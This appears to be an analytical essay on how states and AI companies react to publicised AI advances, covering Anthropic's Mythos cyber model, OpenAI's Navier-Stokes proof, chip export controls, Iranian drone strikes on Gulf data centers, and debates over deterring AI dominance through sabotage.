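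Rivals had some warning because part of the news leaked before the announcement. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a collection of translated Chinese reactions, quotes a technology commentator who already knew from documents leaked through Fortune that Anthropic was planning a class of model larger than its existing ones.

The first response was defensive. By early June, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was giving about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries access to the model. Anthropic said that checking, reporting and patching the flaws had become the bottleneck. Some partners had been using the model for weeks before the announcement, and a confidential program could have found many of the same flaws. The announcement itself probably helped mainly by alerting organisations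 that Anthropic would not have thought to contact.

OpenAI's response is hard to separate from its existing plans. It had given vetted security specialists special access to its models since February and expanded that program soon after Anthropic's announcement. Ding, who models a safety warning as a possible sign of progress, notes that one can't tell from public records whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. Altman called Anthropic's presentation "fear-based marketing", which suggests he saw it as a competitor's move.

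Five months later OpenAI also restricted access to a model's abilities. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI's Astra model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and that only trusted testers would get its strongest cybersecurity abilities at first. OpenAI may have followed Anthropic's example or simply its own safety policy. Either way, it had matched a rival's restriction as well as its capability, which one would not expect from theoretical models in which competitors race by cutting corners. In August the two companies had also joined others in an open letter urging organisations to use the "defenders' window" to repair old weaknesses, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026).

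### How Beijing read it

Anthropic's announcement also said that the United States and its allies must keep a "decisive lead" in AI, so Chinese readers could see a competitive motive in it. No Chinese company was among the partners. In comments translated by ChinaTalk, analysts at the consulting firm IDC in China complained that foreign companies could learn of flaws and fix them early while Chinese companies had to search on their own. The complaint is partly justified, although Chinese users also get published fixes to open-source software such as Linux. Getting a fix late is risky because the fix can show attackers where the flaw was, which makes anyone slow to install it easier to attack.

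A representative of a Chinese think tank asked Anthropic for access to its Mythos model and the company immediately refused, according to a New York Times story relayed in The European Conservative's *Anthropic Rejects Chinese Access to Restricted “Mythos” AI Model*. In June the US government cut off foreign access. That month *Chinese Tech Giants and Academic Institutions Mobilize Against AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026) described Chinese security firms and state universities building up teams of AI agents and human specialists for defence and attack. China had invested in finding software flaws for years, and since 2021 it has required technology companies to report flaws in their products to the government within two days, so Mythos probably sped up work that was already under way.

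By August, Chinese officials feared that the United States could use the AI model Mythos as a cyber weapon, and they resented being denied access to it even for ordinary purposes. The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*, which draws on a Bloomberg report, adds that the officials were drafting sanctions against American AI companies in case Washington acted first. The Standard's *China fears US uses AI models as weapons* says they had no immediate plans to use the sanctions.

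In September China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, publicly named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, notes that Chen did not accuse anyone of using either model against China. His first concern was that hostile forces could use AI to spread political rumours.

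Beijing's situation looks like a security dilemma. Anthropic described a tool for repairing software, but the same tool can find ways to break in, and a state without access to it has little reason to assume that its owner will use it only for repairs. Beijing learned of the threat from the announcement, and it became harder to dismiss once access was refused.

That September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei added to the tension with an essay calling for a global slowdown in AI development, which he said would need China's cooperation, and for continued limits on chip sales to China. Neither government took the essay as a reason to slow down. China's foreign ministry condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*). President Trump played down the calls for a slowdown, saying that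 the United States was ahead and that "whoever wins AI, wins."

### A rumour about mathematics

OpenAI has given an unusually direct account of reacting to a rival's progress. On 1 September 2026, its researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of seven famous questions in mathematics. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says that these rumours and the strong performance of a new internal model inspired the company to try the model on all the problems that were still open.

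OpenAI first set groups of AI agents to work on several problems at once. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to settle a related question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes, which asks whether the motion of a viscous fluid can break down. About 10,000 agents found a solution about 88 hours after the first ones started, and checking the proof by computer took another 17 hours. OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

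The rumour was partly wrong. It concerned Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic but was collaborating with Buckmaster privately. They had solved a version of the Euler problem, not Navier–Stokes. OpenAI learned this only when it contacted them after finishing its own proof. As with the missile gap, a false belief that a rival was ahead had helped prompt OpenAI's work.

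Even a vague rumour can make an attempt look worthwhile, because it suggests that success is possible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a solution is worth $100 million to a company in publicity and an attempt costs $5 million. If the company thinks it has a 2 percent chance of success, the expected value is $2 million and it doesn't try. Hearing that someone else has succeeded might raise its estimate to 10 percent, which makes the expected value $10 million and the attempt worthwhile.

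More than the rumour may have reached OpenAI. Its Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to the pair's, according to Scientific American, though OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck emphatically denied that their work had influenced it. OpenAI says its researchers and agents saw none of that work before it was public. It says it's unlikely, but can't rule out, that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

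OpenAI's interest in turn pressured the pair to publish early. They had wanted to spend weeks making their AI-generated proofs readable, and Buckmaster apologised for the quality of the papers. OpenAI made its announcement 12 hours after theirs, according to Quanta Magazine.

This is good evidence that news of progress can redirect a company's effort within a day, but weaker evidence that such news speeds up AI development. The rumour seems to have changed what the model worked on rather than how fast OpenAI built it. OpenAI had been training the model since 28 August, before it heard the rumour, and says it kept its usual safeguards throughout.

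### The Xinjiang data centers

In July 2025 Bloomberg reported that Chinese companies planned to put more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips into new data centers in China's western deserts. According to The Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers*, Bloomberg's reporters used investment approvals, tender documents and company filings, and confirmed one construction site in Yiwu County, Xinjiang. 3DTested, a hardware site, says that there would be 39 data centers and that a single state-owned one in Yiwu would hold about 70 percent of the computing capacity.

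Some American officials seem to have learned something new from Bloomberg's investigation. People close to US investigations of chip smuggling had not known of the projects. One estimate put the number of restricted chips in China at only 25,000, and the plans called for more than four times as many. But Bloomberg found no evidence that the companies had obtained the chips.

The July 2025 investigation into the Xinjiang plans did not stop the US government from loosening its controls on chip exports to China. Within a week, Nvidia said that the government would let it resume H20 sales there. In December, President Trump said that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, one of the two types of chip named in the plans. The investigation may have strengthened the case for a law that would make exported chips report their location, but members of Congress had already introduced that bill in May.

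China also began its drive for its own chips before the investigation. The government set up a national fund for the industry in 2014 and had a much stronger motive from 2022, when the United States imposed export controls. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible security risks in its H20 chip, citing the American proposals for location tracking. The Financial Times reported that Chinese leaders also felt insulted when the US commerce secretary said that the United States was not selling China its best chips. In November Reuters reported that Beijing had told state-funded data centers to use only Chinese chips.

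Beijing was reacting to American policy and to American officials' statements about it. Reports of smuggling may have contributed indirectly, since they helped create support for chip tracking, and the tracking proposals gave Beijing a reason to distrust Nvidia. Nobody has shown that Bloomberg's investigation in particular affected Beijing's reaction. A more likely long-term effect is the loss of evidence, because China could close public documents such as approvals and tenders to foreigners, as it did with some of its databases in 2023.

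### An accusation from a competitor

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using its Claude models to train their own. *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW* names them as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic alleged that they held long, scripted conversations with Claude to extract step-by-step answers they could use as training data.

Anthropic defended itself by cutting off the access points it knew of. It also urged Washington to tighten export controls on chips and AI services. It had wanted such controls for years, and they would also hold back its competitors. Chinese commentators and many American ones dismissed the accusation as hypocritical, since Anthropic had itself faced accusations over training data.

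In July the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, raised the possibility of sanctions on developers found to have stolen intellectual property. China's commerce ministry threatened "all necessary measures" in reply. The Next Web links Bessent's threat to a new Moonshot model that reportedly rivalled the best American ones. Moonshot's own announcement may have made sanctions seem urgent, even if the accusation of theft supplied the grounds for them.

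### Revealing a weakness but not the method

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies did not say which algorithms were affected, how they had found the weaknesses or exactly when. They had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose.

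Anthropic had been more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described new attacks on two algorithms in detail. One attack weakened a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other worked only on a reduced version of a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use, so publishing the methods gave attackers little to exploit.

The main response to the December findings so far is defensive. On 2 December the US government urged organisations to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. Eight companies backed the government the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). The companies say that these standards rest on different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses. Much of the response came before the statement, and organisations had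 been planning the switch for years, but Anthropic and OpenAI have moved their own deadline from several years away to the first half of 2027.

Even without the method, a rival now knows that such weaknesses exist and that AI models can find them. That may make a search look worthwhile, as the rumour did for OpenAI. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning, but DeepSeek released a comparable model only about four months later.

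Whether the announcement still helps defenders depends on how fast they act. In a hypothetical case, the announcement cuts the time a rival needs to find the weakness from two years to one.

| | Time to switch | Time until the rival finds the weakness | Period of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No announcement | 4 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| Announcement, fast switch | 9 months | 1 year | None |
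| Announcement, slower switch | 3 years | 1 year | 2 years |
| Announcement, no change of plan | 4 years | 1 year | 3 years |

Disclosing a weakness makes organisations that switch quickly safer, but leaves those that ignore the news worse off than if nobody had disclosed it. If the weakness affects encryption, even a quick switch can't protect messages an attacker has already recorded.

The case for disclosure is stronger if rivals would soon have found the weaknesses anyway. Two companies found them separately within months, which suggests that a third with similar models could too. The companies point out that laboratories outside the United States are also doing this research.

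Chinese companies could not freely use Mythos Preview, whereas the post-quantum standards are public, so a Chinese bank can adopt them as easily as an American one. But the US government knows what the weaknesses are and China's presumably does not, so Beijing could reasonably suspect that American intelligence agencies will exploit them before everyone has switched to the new standards.

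## AI data centers as visible targets

Rivals have mostly responded to news of AI progress with more research, tighter controls or software repairs. Iran's bombing of data centers in 2026 showed how easily a state can damage buildings that anyone can photograph from orbit, though Iran wasn't trying to win an AI race. Some strategists think this vulnerability could keep the United States and China from trying to dominate each other with AI, because each could wreck the other's attempt.

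### The strikes on Amazon

Before sunrise on 1 March, the second day of the war, Iranian drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) owned by Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services. According to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*, Amazon said that these two were "directly struck" and that a drone strike close to a third site, in Bahrain, had damaged it. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, counts all three as hit.

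The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and fire suppression systems caused water damage. The strikes disrupted about 60 Amazon services. Banks, payment systems and ride-hailing apps across the Gulf had trouble for more than 24 hours, according to Small Wars Journal (2026).

Amazon divides each region into "availability zones", separate data centers with their own power and cooling, so customers can keep working if one fails. This protects them well against fires and power cuts, which rarely affect two zones at once. But an attacker can choose to hit two, and Iran hit two of the three zones in the UAE. Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, reported that six months later Amazon said it could not restore data held only in one of those zones, and that its Bahrain region was still effectively offline. Most customers had moved elsewhere using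 backups or whatever data they could still reach.

Iran's Fars news agency said that the Bahrain attack was meant to find out how such data centers supported the enemy's military and intelligence work. The Revolutionary Guards later said they had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military. The US military does run some of its computing on Amazon's cloud, but *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, considers it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the particular data centers it attacked did any military work. It suggests that Iran also wanted to scare investors away from the Gulf and disrupt daily life.

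More attacks followed, though several are hard to confirm.

| Date in 2026 | Reported attack | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| 24 March | Drones disrupt Amazon's Bahrain service | Amazon confirmed the disruption but not the damage or exact place |
| 1 April | Fire at a company's site in Bahrain | Bahrain blamed Iran but did not name the company |
| 2 April | Iran claims to have hit an Oracle data center in Dubai | Dubai denied it, then reported debris on the front of an Oracle building |
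| 21 July | Iran claims to have destroyed Amazon's main site in Bahrain with cruise missiles | None when the claim was reported |

Arab News' *Amazon’s cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* (2026) covers the first incident. Network World's *Amazon Middle East datacenter suffers second drone hit* (2026) cites press reports that identify the site of the April fire as Amazon's. In July, Iran said its missile attack was retaliation for an American strike on its unfinished Darkhovin nuclear power plant, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). Amazon's Bahrain region had already been offline for months, so observers could not use an outage to tell whether the missiles had hit anything.

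### The threat to Stargate

Euronews (2026) reported that in March the Iranian news agency Tasnim published a list of about 30 "new targets", including offices and other sites of Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia. Around the start of April the Revolutionary Guards named 18 companies as legitimate targets. W.Media's *Iran threatens US tech companies, Trump says war objectives “nearing completion”* (2026) reported that 16 were American and two were based in the UAE, and that the list included the bank JP Morgan and the aircraft maker Boeing as well as technology companies. The Guards accused American technology and AI companies of helping to choose and track people for assassination. They told employees to leave their workplaces and residents within a kilometre to do the same.

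On 3 April, Iranian military spokesman Ebrahim Zolfaghari threatened OpenAI's Stargate project in a video. He said that if the United States attacked Iran's power plants, Iran would destroy Israeli energy and technology sites and similar companies in the region with American shareholders. The video then zoomed in on what looked like empty desert near Abu Dhabi on Google Maps, with the caption "Nothing stays hidden to our sight, though hidden by Google." A second, night-vision-style image showed a large building site there (Tom's Hardware's *Iran threatens ‘complete and utter annihilation’ of OpenAI's $30B Stargate* (2026)).

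The Emirati company G42 is building the Stargate UAE data center for OpenAI at a cost of more than $30 billion. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* projects that in early 2028 the data center will have the computing power of about 2,021,000 Nvidia H100 chips, almost twice that of the world's largest AI data center today.

Iran doesn't seem to have carried out this threat, even after the United States struck Darkhovin. Iran said it had hit Amazon in Bahrain instead. Stargate UAE was still under construction in September.

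### Whether published maps helped Iran

The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story, says that two people confirmed the location shown in Iran's video, near an air base that hosts American troops, and that the location "was not publicly known". But Epoch AI (2025) announced in November 2025 that it had "located and analysed" the site, and its public page on the project includes a satellite image from that month. The UAE's state news agency had also released a photograph of the construction, which appeared in Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025). An outsider could evidently find the site five months before Iran's video, whether or not most people knew where it was.

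It's unclear whether Google hid the Stargate site. Google has blurred military sites and prisons in France and Belgium, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery*. But builders only began clearing land at Stargate in June 2025, so Google Maps may have been showing an older picture. People found the site even though the map showed blank desert.

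Iran hit the Amazon data centers on the second day of the war, so it probably had their coordinates beforehand. It had years to find them, because Amazon opened its Bahrain region in 2019 and its UAE region in 2022. It could have used a commercial directory, its own satellite pictures or someone who had worked there. Amazon, RUSI and Reuters do not trace the attacks to a published map, but this is only weak evidence that maps were irrelevant, because Iran has little reason to explain how it chose its targets.

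Published information may have been more useful to Iran for identifying which company ran each data center. Iran wanted to hit American companies, but from above an American data center looks much like a Chinese one. A directory that lists operators shows which are American, though not whether a building is used for military work.

Detailed pictures might also show an attacker which part of a data center to hit. Sam Winter-Levy told the Financial Times that knocking out some of the chillers can take the whole facility offline, as Kahn reports. Outside analysts already identify this equipment to estimate compute, so a labelled picture may help an attacker more than an address would. But a state with its own satellite could take and label the pictures without the analysts' help.

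I think Stargate was an attractive target for threats more because it was famous than because its coordinates were known. The project was announced during President Trump's visit to the UAE in 2025, and both governments wanted the world to notice it, so an independent analyst had little to do with making it a target.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the vulnerability of AI data centers can promote stability. If the United States and China can each see and sabotage the other's bid for dominance through AI, neither should attempt one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. They think the two countries are already in this position, because data centers are fairly easy to hack or bomb.

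For the threat to work, a state has to be able to do four things:

- see that its rival has a project that could bring dominance
- judge how close the project is to success, while there is still time to act
- stop the project or set it back a long way
- keep the rival's retaliation from costing more than the danger it removed

The rival also has to believe all this, or the threat won't deter it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bid for dominance costs $30 billion, is worth $100 billion if it succeeds, and will succeed unless someone sabotages it. The bid is then worth making if its chance of escaping sabotage is above 30 percent.

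| Chance the rival notices in time | Chance its sabotage works | Chance the bid escapes | Expected value of the bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 19% | −11 |
| 80% | 80% | 36% | 6 |
| 80% | 50% | 60% | 30 |

In the middle row, noticing and sabotage are each fairly reliable, but together they fail to deter.

The Gulf strikes support only part of the case. Iran could find data centers and damage them with cheap drones. But Amazon's customers moved to other regions, and the company still planned to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure. A large training run is more concentrated than a cloud business, so bombing one site could hurt it more. Even then, a developer that kept copies of a partly trained model could resume elsewhere. AI policy researchers Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney similarly object in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that sabotage may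 only delay a project, which is a much weaker threat than nuclear destruction.

The strikes show even less about retaliation. Iran was already under attack and had little to lose by hitting buildings in the UAE and Bahrain, neither of which has nuclear weapons. A Chinese strike on Mississippi or an American strike on Inner Mongolia would hit the home territory of a nuclear power.

### False alarms and missed projects

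In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND criticised the comparison between sabotaging AI projects and nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, so it does not need to predict anything. A state that relies on sabotage has to strike first, based on its own estimate of where a rival's unfinished project is heading. The researchers also doubted that such a state could count on the sabotage succeeding or on the rival's response being limited.

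The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states would probably watch chips, data centers and electricity use to estimate a rival's progress, but the rival might make its breakthrough through better algorithms. A state could therefore miss a real bid for superintelligence, or attack a project that was never a threat.

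Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a rival is making a bid for dominance, and that warning signs appear in 80 percent of real bids and 10 percent of ordinary projects. When a state sees the signs, the chance of a real bid rises to (0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1), or about 30 percent.

Suppose a successful bid would do the state 100 units of harm and sabotage works half the time. If there is a 30 percent chance that a project is a real bid, sabotage prevents 0.3 × 0.5 × 100 = 15 units of harm on average. If sabotage brings 10 units of harm on the state, including retaliation, the state should attack. Yet about seven in ten such attacks would hit a harmless project, and the state would still overlook one real bid in five. A state that fears its rival's success more will act on weaker evidence. If success would do it 1,000 units of harm, it should attack even when the chance of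 a real bid is just over 2 percent.

If better observation meant that only 2 percent of ordinary projects showed the warning signs, a state that saw them could be 68 percent sure that the bid was real. But a satellite picture of a huge new data center can't provide that much confidence, because a company would build much the same thing to serve customers.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to their critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), arguing that the alternatives to deterrence looked worse and that states don't need to follow every improvement in algorithms. In their view, the main danger is a project in which AI systems take over AI research and improve themselves very quickly. Such a project would need many chips and leave signs that spies could find. They also argued that deterrence doesn't require perfect observation, since a government may hold back merely because it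 fears getting caught.

Secret intelligence from spies can indeed reveal much more than pictures of buildings, so public exposure would add little to this kind of deterrence. A builder's uncertainty about getting caught also doesn't prevent false alarms, which depend on what the watching state believes. There may be no obvious moment when AI stops assisting researchers and starts replacing them, so two governments could disagree in good faith about whether a project had reached that point.

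David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, argued that the line should come before runaway progress begins, since a state that waited until then might have no time to stop it. An earlier line would be easier to check if it limited something visible, such as data center size, but it would also forbid many harmless projects.

### What vulnerability does to a race and to a crisis

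The case for deterrence by sabotage is mainly about arms-race stability, not crisis stability. If both governments expect a rushed project to end in sabotage, they have less reason to rush. Satellite images could support this deterrence, because a data center takes a year or more to build and a rival can watch the construction.

A crisis would be harder to manage. If each government suspected that the other was close to success, each might fear losing its last chance to act, and might hurry, hide its work or sabotage its rival first. Pictures would help little by then, because the last steps would take place inside finished buildings. Exposure therefore seems more likely to slow a race in its early years than to calm a crisis near the end.

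A nuclear first strike can reduce an enemy's ability to hit back by destroying its missiles, but destroying its data centers leaves its nuclear weapons intact. The enemy could still retaliate, which should make an attacker more cautious.

*Superintelligence Strategy* suggests putting data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to escalate. The Stargate UAE data center is outside Abu Dhabi but near an air base with American troops, so a missile aimed at one site could easily look like an attack on the other.

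### Hardening, dispersal and less disclosure

The UAE is revising its plans for a 5-gigawatt campus that was meant to cover 26 square kilometres, with Stargate as its first part. Officials will now probably spread the rest across the country, according to people who spoke to Reuters. Officials are also considering air defences, underground buildings, blast-resistant concrete and backup cooling, and might put the most sensitive military data inside mountains. Reuters could not establish how close the new plan was to completion. G42 said that work was going ahead as planned.

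Air defences help, but a few drones will probably get through. By 6 May, 253 of the 5,208 drones Iran had launched, or about 5 percent, had hit something (Soliman 2026, *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*). If each drone had an independent 5 percent chance of hitting, an attacker that sent 20 at one data center would have a 64 percent chance of at least one hit. Soliman is more optimistic. He thinks the figures show that defending data centers is feasible, and suggests either giving them their own air defences or relying on national ones.

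Building underground costs more and takes longer. In *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*, Jones (2026) quotes Larry Hall, whose company sells bunkers, as estimating that underground construction in the United States costs more than $2,000 per square foot, twice as much as building above ground. Hall also estimates that it takes more than three years, compared with one and a half to three above ground. By these figures, a shelter for an average data center might cost $200 million before power, cooling and servers. That is a small fraction of the $7.6 billion that Epoch AI estimates for Stargate's first two buildings, so the delay probably matters more than the price.

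The time it takes to bury data centers could also create danger between rivals. If sabotage keeps two states from racing, a state that buries its data centers escapes that restraint, even if it only wants to protect them from drones. Its rival could see the digging and would have a reason to act before the work was finished.

Protection against spies and hackers creates a similar problem. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the American think tank IAPS, recommends a security standard to protect AI data centers against theft and sabotage by foreign states. One good reason for such a standard is that a thief could steal a model worth hundreds of millions of dollars. But if secret sabotage became impossible, a state determined to stop a rival could only attack openly.

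A cheaper option for customers is to keep copies of their data in another region. Investors and insurers can't protect themselves so easily. In Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era*, Joe Dominguez, who runs the American power company Constellation, asked "who's going to insure a $20 billion facility" that a $5,000 drone can destroy. Even so, Soliman found Gulf leaders determined to continue, and the investment firm Brookfield confirmed that its $20 billion data center partnership in Qatar would go ahead.

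Some publishers now disclose less. Data Center Map, the directory that published *Stargate UAE*, gives addresses and coordinates in parts of the Middle East only to paying subscribers, citing the geopolitical situation. Another directory, Baxtel, marks the location of Stargate UAE as withheld in *OpenAI*. Requiring a subscription might keep an armed group without satellites from locating a data center, but it would hardly stop a government that has one.

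Epoch AI's Stargate UAE page was still online in November 2026, but its newest satellite image was a year old. Epoch expected the first two buildings to start running that December, based partly on that image. If the UAE spreads the rest of the campus across smaller or underground sites, it will be harder for outsiders to bomb or count.
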